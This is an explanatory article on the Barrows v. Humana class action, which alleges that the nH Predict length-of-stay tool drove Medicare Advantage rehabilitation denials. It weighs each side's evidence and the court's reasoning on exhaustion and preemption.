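# Barrows v. Humana: the lawsuit over nH Predict and Medicare Advantage rehabilitation coverage

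## How does a Medicare Advantage plan end rehabilitation coverage, and what does nH Predict do?

Barrows v. Humana is a proposed nationwide class action in the federal district court for the Western District of Kentucky. Five plaintiffs allege that the insurer Humana let a prediction tool called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for nursing-home and rehabilitation care. Humana says physicians made every denial. The plaintiffs filed the case on 12 December 2023. Four claims under state common law remain, according to the parties' *Rule 26F Report* (2025). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

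Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Beneficiaries can get coverage directly from the government, through Original Medicare, or from private insurers under contract with the government, through Medicare Advantage (also called Part C). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program and regulates the private plans. Since about 2023, slightly more than half of beneficiaries have been in private plans, according to Humana's *Defendant’s Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs’ First Amended Complaint* (2025). A private plan may add benefits, but it must cover what Original Medicare covers and follow the same coverage rules.

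The dispute concerns post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay. Most of it takes place in skilled nursing facilities, nursing homes where, for example, a patient with a broken hip gets daily therapy until she can manage elsewhere. Medicare pays for such a stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day and can practically get it only in a facility. Someone who needs therapy twice a week, or who could get it just as well at home, does not qualify, as UnitedHealth Group points out in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a parallel Minnesota lawsuit over nH Predict.

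Coverage also stops after 100 days, and the two sides describe this limit differently. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes patients who have had a three-day hospital stay as "typically entitled to up to 100 days". Humana admits only that a plan can cover a maximum of 100 days when the patient meets Medicare's criteria. Humana's description is more accurate, because a patient who stops needing daily skilled care on day 15 is not entitled to coverage on day 16. The plaintiffs also allege that patients rarely get past 14 days before the denials begin, but a short stay is evidence of wrongdoing only if the patient still needed daily skilled care when it ended.

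A Medicare Advantage plan can save money by ending a nursing facility stay early. CMS pays the plan a fixed monthly sum for each member, adjusted for the member's health, and the plan keeps whatever it does not spend on care. The plan usually does not pay for days it declines to cover. But Humana notes that payment arrangements with facilities vary, and a plan that pays a flat fee per stay saves little by shortening one. If a patient goes home too soon, the plan may also have to pay for another hospital stay.

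Cost control is not improper in itself. CMS (2023) has described prior authorization and similar tools, which the industry calls utilization management, as ways to limit unnecessary services and contain costs. naviHealth, the contractor that reviewed post-acute care for Humana, listed "lower medical expenses" among the results of its service in a slide presentation. But a plan saves the same money by denying a necessary day of care as by denying an unnecessary one, so it matters a great deal who reviews a stay and how.

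### From admission to federal court

The hospital or facility normally asks the plan to approve a stay before the patient moves, a step called prior authorization. After admission, the plan checks at intervals whether the patient still qualifies, which insurers call concurrent or continued-stay review. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does this for UnitedHealthcare's plans through care coordinators, who are typically nurses or physical therapists. A coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny care themselves.

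If the medical director finds that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage stating when payment will stop. Medicare's regulations require at least two days' notice, and patients in this case received close to that minimum. JoAnne Barrows, the first named plaintiff, received her notice on or around 9 December 2021, for coverage ending on 11 December. A patient who objects must contact a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent reviewer under contract with Medicare, by noon on the day before coverage ends, which can be less than 24 hours after a two-day notice arrives.

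When a patient appeals, the plan must explain specifically why it is stopping payment, and it bears the burden of proof, as CMS reminded insurers in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). The QIO must rule by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. If it sides with the patient, coverage continues, but the plan can review the stay again and issue another notice. Humana admits that one plaintiff received a new notice the day after a QIO reinstated her coverage. If the QIO sides with the plan, the patient can stay, but she must pay for it unless she wins a later appeal.

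Appeals of a refused prior authorization follow a different process, at least at first. The table lists the patient's deadlines under the regulations that governed the disputed denials.

| Stage | Plan ends coverage during a stay | Plan refuses prior authorization |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | QIO, by noon on the day before coverage ends | The plan itself, within 60 days |
| Second appeal | QIO again, within 60 days; it has 14 days to decide | Independent review entity; the plan forwards the file |
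| Third appeal | Administrative law judge (ALJ), within 60 days | Same |
| Fourth appeal | Medicare Appeals Council, within 60 days | Same |
| Lawsuit | Federal district court, within 60 days | Same |

The ALJ is a federal hearing officer, and both the ALJ stage and the lawsuit require a minimum sum in dispute. In describing the second route, the plaintiffs mistakenly call Maximus a QIO. Maximus, which upheld the refusal of plaintiff Dolly Balani's inpatient rehabilitation, is an independent review entity, as Humana says. It took up her case only after one of Humana's medical directors had reconsidered the refusal and confirmed it. A patient already in a facility gets a quick ruling from an outside reviewer, while one waiting for a place must first ask the insurer to reconsider its refusal. If she requests an expedited decision, the insurer has 72 hours to make it.

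In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky describes a five-step process that claimants must finish before they can sue over a claim arising under the Medicare Act. Lawyers call this requirement exhaustion, and Humana has used it as a defense. It is hard to say how long the process generally takes. The plaintiffs cite a hospital executive who told the health news outlet STAT that appeals can last up to two and a half years. An ALJ ruled against Balani about two months after her request, but her further appeal to the Council still had no date when the plaintiffs amended their complaint in April 2024. Even two months is a long wait for a patient who must either pay the facility's bill or leave.

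### What the tool predicts

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, which is not a defendant in this case. Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, bought the company in May 2020, when it managed post-acute care for 4.5 million Medicare Advantage members, according to MedCity News' *naviHealth trades hands again with Optum acquisition* (2020). A competitor has therefore owned Humana's contractor for most of the period in dispute. In January 2024 naviHealth became Optum Home & Community Care, as BenefitsPRO (2025) reported.

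Humana has since moved its skilled nursing reviews to OneHome, a home-care company it acquired (HIT Consultant, 2021). OneHome announced the change in a letter to nursing facilities dated 30 September 2025, saying it would take over the reviews from 1 February 2026 and use a software platform called Anna. The letter does not mention naviHealth or nH Predict, so it does not establish when the tool last made a prediction for a Humana member.

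Most of what is known about how nH Predict makes a prediction comes from the plaintiffs. *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date. The plaintiffs also allege that the tool determines when Humana stops paying, and that it recommends refusing prior authorization when it predicts no need for care. They rely on STAT's reporting to describe the tool and reproduce a sample output sheet from a naviHealth presentation. None of this came from Humana's internal files. The court's 2025 opinion states without qualification that Humana uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but that is the plaintiffs' allegation, which the judge had to take as true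 at that stage.

UnitedHealth Group gives naviHealth's side, through declarations by two witnesses. In this version nH Predict is a "care support tool" for planning a patient's discharge. Its report covers:

- the functional gains the patient may make in the facility
- the help she will need from caregivers afterwards
- her risk of going back to the hospital
- the likely length of stay and intensity of therapy
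- where similar patients went on discharge

According to the filing, only medical directors deny coverage, and they do so without relying on the tool. About 122 of them work at naviHealth, alongside roughly 2,000 care coordinators. The coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that they did before. naviHealth also says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals. If that is also true for Humana's members, it would weaken Balani's claim, because Humana refused to cover her care at an inpatient rehabilitation hospital.

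This account needs some caution because it comes from a litigant's brief and describes UnitedHealthcare's plans, not Humana's. In the same brief, the company resists handing over documents on how it designed the tool. Humana takes a similar position in less detail, saying that it did not use nH Predict to make adverse coverage determinations.

Both sides accept that the tool estimates a length of stay from what happened to similar patients. Such an estimate can be accurate on average but badly wrong for an individual patient. If it is near the middle of the range, about half of the comparable patients stayed longer. Some past stays presumably ended because an insurer stopped paying, so the records would partly reflect earlier coverage decisions as well as medical need.

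The prediction's effect on coverage depends on how the reviewer uses it. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for a woman of 84 with a broken hip. The coordinator orders a walker, arranges help at home and books a review for day 15. On day 15 the therapist's notes show that she still cannot stand without two people holding her, so the coordinator approves another week. The prediction was wrong, but she keeps her coverage. Now suppose that managers expect stays to end close to the predicted date. The coordinator refers her case to a physician because that date is near, and the physician, who has many such files, reads the notes looking for reasons to discharge her. The physician signs the denial, but the decision was in effect based on the prediction. The plaintiffs allege something like the second case. They say that employees had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days and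 were disciplined if they deviated. Humana denies this.

UnitedHealth Group concedes that care coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the dates of their reviews, although they set the final schedule using their clinical judgment. The tool can therefore affect when a stay comes up for possible denial even if no physician sees its output. Denials clustered around the predicted discharge dates would fit the plaintiffs' claims, but honest reviews clustered around those dates would produce the same pattern. It would be more informative to know what reviewers did when a patient's records contradicted the prediction.

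### The federal rule on individual assessment

42 CFR 422.101(c) is the regulation closest to this question. CMS revised it in April 2023, for coverage beginning on 1 January 2024. A plan must now decide whether care is medically necessary using Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. It may not deny basic benefits based on criteria from outside the rule, and it must involve its medical director "where appropriate".

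The regulation does not mention algorithms, but CMS addressed them in a memo to all Medicare Advantage insurers on 6 February 2024. One of its examples describes a tool much like nH Predict. A plan may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but it may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone. The patient must no longer need the level of care when coverage stops, and the plan can establish this only by reassessing her before it sends the notice. CMS added that a tool would break the rule if it decided coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

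The word "alone" leaves room for argument. A plan may consult a prediction if it then properly reassesses the patient. A reassessment done as a formality presumably does not comply, but the memo contains no test for distinguishing it from a proper one.

CMS has amended section 422.101 several times since then. The version in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* (2026), current to 9 July 2026, keeps the individual test and still has no reference to algorithms. The agency proposed separate language on artificial intelligence in late 2024 but left it out of the April 2025 final rule.

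Most of the plaintiffs were denied coverage before the revised rule took effect. Barrows lost her coverage in 2021, Susan Hagood in 2022 and Lorraine Kohl in 2023, and Humana refused Balani's rehabilitation in December 2023. Only Sharon Merkley received denials after the rule took effect, the last of them in March 2024. The new wording did not apply to the earlier decisions. However, plans already had to follow Original Medicare's coverage rules, including the daily-care test for nursing facilities, and CMS described its 2023 changes as a mix of "requirements and clarifications". The plaintiffs can therefore still argue that plans were already required to assess patients individually.

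## What do the plaintiffs allege, and how does Humana answer?

*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in April 2024, challenges the process behind Humana's denials and does not ask the court to overturn any particular one. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced individual review, that staff who departed from its predictions faced discipline or dismissal, and that Humana did not tell its members any of this. They say Humana's denial letters gave other reasons as a pretext, and that its employees refused to release the tool's reports because they were "proprietary". They also allege that Humana's motives went beyond spending less on care, because following the predictions meant it did not have to pay doctors to study each case and it could expect very few patients to appeal.

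The plaintiffs do not state what nH Predict predicted for any of them, so nobody can yet compare the predicted discharge dates with the dates coverage stopped. Their histories are circumstantial evidence that can make a decision look careless but cannot show what caused it.

### JoAnne Barrows

Barrows was 86 when she fell at home in November 2021 and broke her leg. Doctors at a Minnesota hospital put it in a cast and ordered her to keep all weight off it for six weeks. She moved to a skilled nursing facility on 26 November. Humana ended her coverage on 11 December, four weeks before the order was due to end. Her doctor recommended more rehabilitation. According to the plaintiffs, she was bedridden and had a catheter.

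Her family appealed and lost. They paid for the facility themselves, then moved her to a cheaper assisted living home, where they say poor care made her worse. Around 22 December they took her home, although she could not use the leg or get to the toilet without help. She died in November 2024, and her estate has taken her place in the lawsuit.

The reviewer who rejected the appeal worked for Livanta, a QIO. According to Humana's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2024), Livanta found that Barrows no longer met Medicare's requirements for a skilled nursing facility. A patient who must stay off a broken leg needs a lot of help, but not necessarily daily skilled care, because a therapist may have little to do until the bone heals.

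Still, a QIO can be wrong about such a patient. STAT's *Denied by AI* (2023) describes Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member who also had orders to keep off a broken leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and a couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended. Livanta sided with the insurer. An ALJ later found that Millam was still "a safety risk" and ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay in full. Barrows's appeal stopped at the first level, so no judge considered whether she still qualified.

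### Sharon Merkley

Merkley has Parkinson's disease. In November 2023 she went to the hospital with severe hives and could not walk, and doctors diagnosed bullous pemphigoid, an autoimmune skin disease. On 16 November she moved to a skilled nursing facility in Kentucky. Humana's approval letter gave no length of stay. The next day, naviHealth sent a letter approving "3" units, presumably days.

The first Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage came on 6 December. Kepro, the QIO, overturned it a day later, finding that Merkley could not walk, could stand for only 25 seconds, needed two people to help her move in bed and had an open wound on her lower back. Eleven more notices followed over two stays.

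| Notice | Coverage to end | Kepro's decision on the first appeal |
|---|---|---|
| *First stay* | | |
| 6 December 2023 | 8 December | Overturned, 7 December |
| 11 December | 13 December | Overturned, 13 December |
| 14 December | 16 December | Overturned, 16 December |
| 20 December | 22 December | Overturned, 21 December |
| 22 December | 24 December | Overturned, 23 December |
| 28 December | 30 December | Overturned, 29 December |
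| 5 January 2024 | 7 January | Upheld, 6 January |
| *Second stay* | | |
| 14 February | 16 February | Overturned, 15 February |
| 19 February | 21 February | Overturned, 21 February |
| 26 February | 28 February | Overturned, 27 February |
| 5 March | 7 March | Overturned, 7 March |
| 11 March | 13 March | Upheld, 13 March |

After losing a second appeal in January, Merkley went home. She still could not walk and had open sores. She says Humana then refused to pay for an injection that controlled her skin disease. By 1 February she was back in hospital, and five days later she entered another nursing facility.

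Kepro overturned ten of the twelve notices on the first appeal. The plaintiffs say Merkley also lost her second appeal against the last notice. Humana says she won it, which would make eleven reversals, and cites a letter of 18 March 2024 in which Kepro reinstated her coverage. A reinstatement would also complicate her claim for money. She says she has paid $10,000 and owes another $15,000 for care from 14 March onwards, but Humana should have paid for at least part of that period if Kepro did reinstate her coverage.

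Humana issued each new notice between one and seven days after a reversal. A woman who could stand for only 25 seconds on 7 December was unlikely to be ready to leave by the 13th, although the rules allow a plan to review a stay again and some patients improve quickly. The sequence suggests that the reviewers gave little weight to her condition, but it does not show what they followed instead. A predicted discharge date, a manager's target or a habit of reviewing every stay twice a week could each produce this pattern.

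### Susan Hagood, Lorraine Kohl and Dolly Balani

Susan Hagood entered a nursing facility in October 2022 after sepsis and a spinal infection. Humana paid for 19 days and then ended coverage, and an administrative law judge upheld the termination. Her family reports more than $24,000 in costs. The plaintiffs say Humana told her on 27 November that coverage had stopped two weeks earlier, but Humana, citing the judge's decision, says the notice was dated 11 November. Humana's later answer gives the date as 11 December, probably by mistake.

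Lorraine Kohl broke one hip in December 2022 and the other in January 2023, the second while she was in the nursing facility. Livanta upheld Humana's first termination of her coverage. Humana then refused to authorize her return to the facility but reversed that decision on appeal. It ended her coverage again in March, leaving her with a bill of $22,806.70. The plaintiffs say Livanta upheld the March termination too. Humana states in one paragraph of its answer that Livanta reinstated her coverage and in the next that it did not.

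Dolly Balani paid $8,724 for one week in an inpatient rehabilitation hospital, half the stay her doctor had recommended. Maximus and an administrative law judge both upheld Humana's refusal to cover it.

The two sides quote different parts of Livanta's decision on Kohl's March appeal. The plaintiffs quote its finding that Kohl needed "maximal help to total dependence" to dress, bathe and use the toilet. Humana quotes the sentences that follow, in which Livanta concluded that she no longer needed skilled services and could move elsewhere. Under Medicare's daily-care test, a patient can need that much help and still not need skilled services.

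Livanta's reasoning is somewhat suspect, though. When it rejected Kohl's first appeal, it wrote that no documented medical issues supported "the need for daily skilled nursing care". STAT quotes nearly the same sentence from Livanta's decision on Millam more than two years earlier. The sentence looks like standard wording, so it is weak evidence that anyone read the file closely.

In its March 2024 motion, Humana said that outside reviewers had upheld its decisions at every level the plaintiffs had tried. This was true of Barrows and Hagood, the only plaintiffs at the time, but not of Merkley, who joined a month later. Still, the four plaintiffs other than Merkley contested six decisions and, by their own account, won only one. The reviewers judged whether each patient qualified for coverage, not how Humana had made its decision, so these losses do not refute the allegation about the process.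 But they make it harder to argue that the process denied these four people coverage they were owed.

### Where the complaint's figures come from

The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, citing a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans mostly cover people under 65, and their members do not use Medicare's appeals process, so the figure is almost no evidence of how often Humana's Medicare Advantage members appeal. STAT found nearly 150,000 requests to review Medicare Advantage denials in 2022, 58% more than in 2020, in a federal database that mostly tracks prior authorization disputes and misses many appeals.

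The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They plead this "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it, and they cite no source. A better-sourced companion figure comes from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said at a 2023 hearing on Medicare Advantage that appeals reverse over 80% of prior authorization denials. But that figure is for prior authorization, and most of the disputed decisions in this case ended a stay that Humana had already approved.

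Even an accurate reversal rate would not be the tool's error rate, because it covers only the denials that patients appeal. If both of the plaintiffs' figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody tests the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make denials look worse than they are, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that Humana sometimes agrees to pay instead of contesting a case before an administrative law judge, which would count as a reversal even though no judge had ruled.

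Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its predicted stays with how long patients needed care, including all patients whose coverage was not cut short. When STAT investigated the tool in 2023, naviHealth had published no study of its real-world performance.

The complaint's claim that patients rarely get past 14 days before the denials begin also has a narrow basis. It comes from Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer whom STAT interviewed about the Medicare Advantage patients she represents. People usually go to a lawyer like her because an insurer has cut them off, so her experience doesn't show what happens to the typical patient.

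The plaintiffs' most damaging figure, a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, comes from STAT's reporting on UnitedHealth. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarizes STAT's finding that the company had pressed medical staff to end payments strictly in line with the algorithm. STAT's prize entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% figure as an overall target at naviHealth, where employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs. The target can hardly have applied to each patient, since 1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours. As an average, it would let some stays run long if others ended early, which could pressure reviewers to find patients to send home.

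The plaintiffs apply the staff target to Humana because Humana uses the same model. This inference is weak, since managers set the target and it isn't part of the software. A stronger argument would be that naviHealth reviewed care for both insurers, so the same managers may have imposed the same target on Humana's cases. However, the plaintiffs cite no document showing that the managers did so.

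### What the investigations add

STAT's best evidence about how physicians used the tool concerns Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth client. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

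naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations. It is hard to square this with a physician citing a prediction as a reason to end coverage. Walter's case shows that a doctor's involvement does not guarantee independence from the tool. But it is one case, from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and it involved a different insurer.

According to STAT, Huberty said that her clients never saw the tool's report and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients, though not necessarily the report itself.

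A Senate panel also questioned some of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers about denials and algorithms in November 2023, according to Axios' *Class-action suit accuses another Medicare insurer of using AI to deny care* (2023). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS and concluded that more intervention was necessary (Ziegler, 2026). In its October 2024 report, the subcommittee accused insurers of intentionally using prior authorization to raise profits. From 2019 to 2022, all three companies denied prior authorization requests much more often for post-acute care than for other kinds of treatment, according to a passage quoted in Hoerner's (2025) submission to the North Dakota legislature.

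This finding covers Humana directly, which most of STAT's examples do not. But it concerns prior authorization, so it is more relevant to Balani than to Barrows or Merkley. It also has an innocent explanation. STAT notes that nursing homes spent decades keeping patients as long as they could, sometimes billing Medicare for unnecessary care, and an insurer that looked hard for waste would refuse more requests there. The higher refusal rate is a good reason to examine Humana's reviews, but it does not show that nH Predict is the cause.

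### Humana's answer

Humana at first said little about the facts. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported in March 2024 that the company had called the claims "false" and "sensationalized" but had spent most of its motion arguing that the case did not belong in court. Humana responded to each allegation in its September 2025 answer to the amended complaint.

| The plaintiffs' allegation | Humana's response |
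|---|---|
| nH Predict decides coverage | Denied. Physician medical directors decide each case individually, using only Medicare's criteria |
| Staff must keep stays within 1% of the prediction | Denied |
| Employees withhold the tool's reports from patients and doctors | Denied |
| naviHealth pays bonuses to staff who stay under a length-of-stay "budget" | Humana lacks the knowledge to respond |
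| Appeals reverse over 90% of denials | Humana lacks the knowledge to respond |
| Humana follows a lost appeal with a new denial to wear patients down | Denied. The plaintiffs misdescribe the rules for ongoing care |

A defendant may plead a lack of knowledge, and the court treats that as a denial. It is an odd response to the reversal rate, because Humana presumably keeps records of its own appeals. Humana offered no figure to replace the one it disputes. Neither side's pleading is evidence, and neither side has yet had to prove its account.

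Humana's central denial has become broader. In a footnote to the 2024 motion, Humana rejected the claim that it used the tool to deny coverage "without human intervention". A physician could still have relied heavily on a prediction. Humana now says that medical directors base denials "solely" on Medicare's criteria for skilled nursing facilities. That would rule out such reliance, but a care coordinator could still use the prediction to choose which cases to send to a physician.

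The plaintiffs have changed their emphasis too. In the complaint, they said that Humana let patients' needs be "wholly determined by AI", but in the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), they call nH Predict the "primary deciding factor" and say that naviHealth forced its nurses and physicians to follow it. This version is more plausible, and Humana cannot defeat it just by showing that a physician signed every denial. It would need to show that the physicians were free to disagree with the prediction and sometimes did.

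Humana admits that it hired naviHealth to review post-acute care. It says the contract covered only certain types of care, in certain states or areas that changed over time, and not necessarily every member in those areas. Humana denies owning nH Predict and does not explain in its answer what naviHealth's staff did with the tool when they reviewed Humana members' care.

In the joint report, Humana also says that at least one of the five plaintiffs had no involvement with nH Predict "in any capacity". It does not name the person or say that the same is true of the other four. Humana argues that the court would have to examine nH Predict outputs person by person, which implies that outputs exist for some members. Balani is the plaintiff most likely to have had no involvement with the tool, because naviHealth says it does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals. Merkley and Kohl are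 more likely to have had a prediction, since both say they received letters about their coverage from naviHealth.

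## Why did the judge let four of the eight claims proceed?

Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky filed her ruling on Humana's motion to dismiss on 15 August 2025. She let four claims proceed because she read them as complaints that the plaintiffs had paid for individual review by medical professionals and not received it. On that reading, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that Humana owed anyone another day of care, so exhaustion and preemption, which have stopped many similar lawsuits, did not bar the claims.

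Humana challenged the complaint on its face, so Jennings had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and her ruling settles no disputed fact. She also noted that, apart from its exhaustion and preemption arguments, Humana's motion had only one paragraph on whether the alleged facts amounted to a valid claim. As a result, nobody pressed her to examine whether Humana's contract contains the promise that the plaintiffs rely on.

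### How the plaintiffs rewrote their case

The four claims survived in large part because the plaintiffs redrafted their complaint. The original, *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), had two plaintiffs and 26 claims, 21 of them for insurance bad faith under the laws of different states. On 20 March 2024 Humana moved to dismiss it, arguing that every claim was really a demand for Medicare benefits. A month later the plaintiffs replaced it with *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint*, which had five plaintiffs and eight claims. They now said they were challenging Humana's process "and not the denial of any individual claim", and they reworded the claims to match.

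| Subject | December 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to members | Humana "wrongfully terminated" their coverage | nH Predict "determined" their coverage |
| Breach of contract | Humana used the tool "to unreasonably deny" claims | Humana used the tool "to resolve" claims |
| Losses from the breach of good faith | Include unpaid benefits "in the millions" | No mention of unpaid benefits |
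| Why Humana's gain was unjust | It charged for a service it did not deliver and withheld "medical payments owed" | It charged for a service it did not deliver |

The plaintiffs also cut a sentence saying that Medicare Advantage plans must follow Medicare's rules, which had left them open to the argument that the dispute belonged in Medicare's own appeals process. They added a fraud claim, quotations from Humana's plan documents, and the monthly premiums of the three new plaintiffs, which ranged from $46 for Merkley to $262.10 for Balani.

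The complaint still contains parts of the old case. The plaintiffs continue to call the denials wrongful, describe the bills they paid for care, and seek damages for emotional distress, which is an odd remedy for an overpriced insurance policy. Jennings agreed that the background sections were closely tied to decisions about benefits, but she judged each claim by its own wording.

### Did the plaintiffs have to finish their appeals?

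A claimant must exhaust Medicare's appeals before suing over a claim "arising under" the Medicare Act, and none of the five plaintiffs had done so. In *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a claim "inextricably intertwined" with a claim for benefits can arise under the Act even when the plaintiff sues under another law. Without this test, a patient could relabel a dispute over benefits as a breach of contract and go straight to court.

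Humana said the plaintiffs were doing that. It cited a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in Michigan dismissed a suit by a patient whom Aetna had refused inpatient rehabilitation. She had sued for breach of contract and of good faith, but the court held that she ultimately wanted coverage. Humana also cited *Uhm v. Humana* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed contract claims over prescription drug coverage as "creatively disguised claims for benefits".

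Jennings asked what the plaintiffs would have to prove. If Humana promised individual review but let software decide instead, a member could prove that breach, and show that she had overpaid for her plan, without proving that she still needed skilled care on any particular day. She could do so even if she had never entered a nursing facility. Jennings pointed out that the contract and good-faith claims cover everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, whether or not they ever sought benefits.

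On this reasoning, the plaintiffs did not have to exhaust their administrative appeals before suing for breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud, or before requesting an order making Humana change its process. They did have to do so for the North Carolina unfair competition claim, because in that claim they alleged that the tool led to premature refusals of care.

The ruling leaves a smaller case than the complaint might suggest. Jennings wrote that plaintiffs who want damages for "receiving a lesser product" need not exhaust administrative remedies, but those who must prove that a denial was wrong do. Kohl would seem to need that proof to recover what she was billed for her last month in the nursing facility, but not to get back part of her $224 monthly premium.

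Six months earlier, Judge John Tunheim had taken the opposite view of exhaustion in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a parallel lawsuit over nH Predict that made very similar allegations and was brought by some of the same lawyers. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he acknowledged that the plaintiffs were challenging the process, but held that all of their claims required exhaustion because they "clearly arise from a denial of benefits". Tunheim based his decision on where the dispute came from, whereas Jennings considered what the plaintiffs would need to prove.

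Jennings's approach fits the wording of the test better than Tunheim's. If a member can win without anyone deciding whether she qualified for care, it is hard to call her claim inextricable from a claim for benefits. Tunheim's view still has some force, since the named plaintiffs would probably not have sued if Humana had kept paying.

Humana also argued that the plaintiffs should have sued the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who defends the final Medicare decision when a patient challenges it in court. Jennings rejected this argument in a footnote, following Tunheim, who had held that people can sue private companies that run Medicare plans for the government.

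### Why the judge excused the unfinished appeals

Jennings also waived the exhaustion requirement for any claim to which it did apply. A court can never waive the first step, presenting a claim for benefits, but she found that the plaintiffs had done this by asking Humana for coverage. A court may excuse the later steps after considering the factors in *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986): whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm and whether further appeals would be futile.

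She found irreparable harm because patients who go without care during an appeal can suffer medical setbacks that a later payment cannot undo. She also found that completing the appeals process would be futile, based on two of the plaintiffs' allegations. They say Humana issues a new denial when a patient wins, as it repeatedly did with Merkley. They also say it pays most of the few claims that reach an administrative law judge, so that nobody ever completes the process.

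The allegation about paying claims fits poorly with the plaintiffs' own histories. Hagood and Balani both lost before an administrative law judge, and Humana paid neither of them. Balani then appealed to the Medicare Appeals Council, but Hagood apparently did not do so in time. Jennings did not discuss either history when she found that further administrative appeals would be futile.

She also quoted a stricter standard without applying it. In *Southern Rehabilitation Group* (2013), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky, said that the Supreme Court had "sharply limited" the *Bowen* exception, so that it applies only where enforcing the appeals requirement "would mean no review at all". Jennings quoted this, then weighed the three *Bowen* considerations without mentioning it again. Tunheim was not bound by that decision, because Minnesota is in a different circuit.

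Whether the plaintiffs could meet the stricter standard depends on what counts as review. A member who loses at every stage can ask a federal judge whether she qualified for care, which is a form of review. But in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the plaintiffs argue that Medicare's reviewers can only reinstate one person's benefits and cannot order Humana to stop using nH Predict, so nobody would ever review the process itself. The argument is reasonable, but "no review at all" is strong language, and a higher court could decide that late and partial review is enough.

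For now the waiver has little practical effect, because the only claim Jennings specifically held to require exhaustion was the North Carolina competition claim, which she dismissed as preempted. But if a higher court adopted Tunheim's view of exhaustion, all four surviving claims would depend on the waiver.

### Does federal law displace the claims?

The Medicare Advantage statute has its own preemption clause. Federal standards for these plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except for state laws on licensing and solvency. Before 2003, the clause displaced only state law that was inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress removed that condition, so a state law can now be preempted even if a plan could comply with both it and the federal standards.

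The plaintiffs argued that the clause covers only statutes and regulations, not judge-made common law. They relied on *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), where the Supreme Court read similar words in a boating safety law that way. Tunheim had already rejected this argument because the boating law refers to "a" law or regulation, while the Medicare clause refers to "any", and because the boating law expressly preserves common-law claims. Jennings also accepted that the clause can reach common law. She asked whether each claim would regulate the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrate the purpose of one.

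Humana argued that the plaintiffs were objecting to the process for deciding coverage, which CMS regulates. It said that even a broken promise in the Evidence of Coverage was a federal matter, because CMS prohibits plans from misleading their members and can penalize those that do. It also argued that the Evidence of Coverage is not a contract, because CMS writes most of it.

Jennings answered the last point by quoting the document's statement that it is "part of our contract with you". She followed Tunheim on the rest, reasoning that a court can decide whether Humana kept its promises by interpreting the contract, without deciding whether Medicare law allows a plan to use AI.

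The judge's reply on CMS enforcement was less convincing. She wrote that, if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no member would complete the appeals process. But Humana had described CMS's power to penalize plans directly, which does not seem to depend on anyone's appeal.

Treating contract claims differently from other claims makes sense if Humana voluntarily promised something. A court that enforces such a promise is holding Humana to terms it offered, whereas a court that applies North Carolina's competition law to coverage decisions is letting the state regulate a Medicare plan. But the promise is hard to identify. Tunheim based his reasoning on a statement in UnitedHealthcare's document that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

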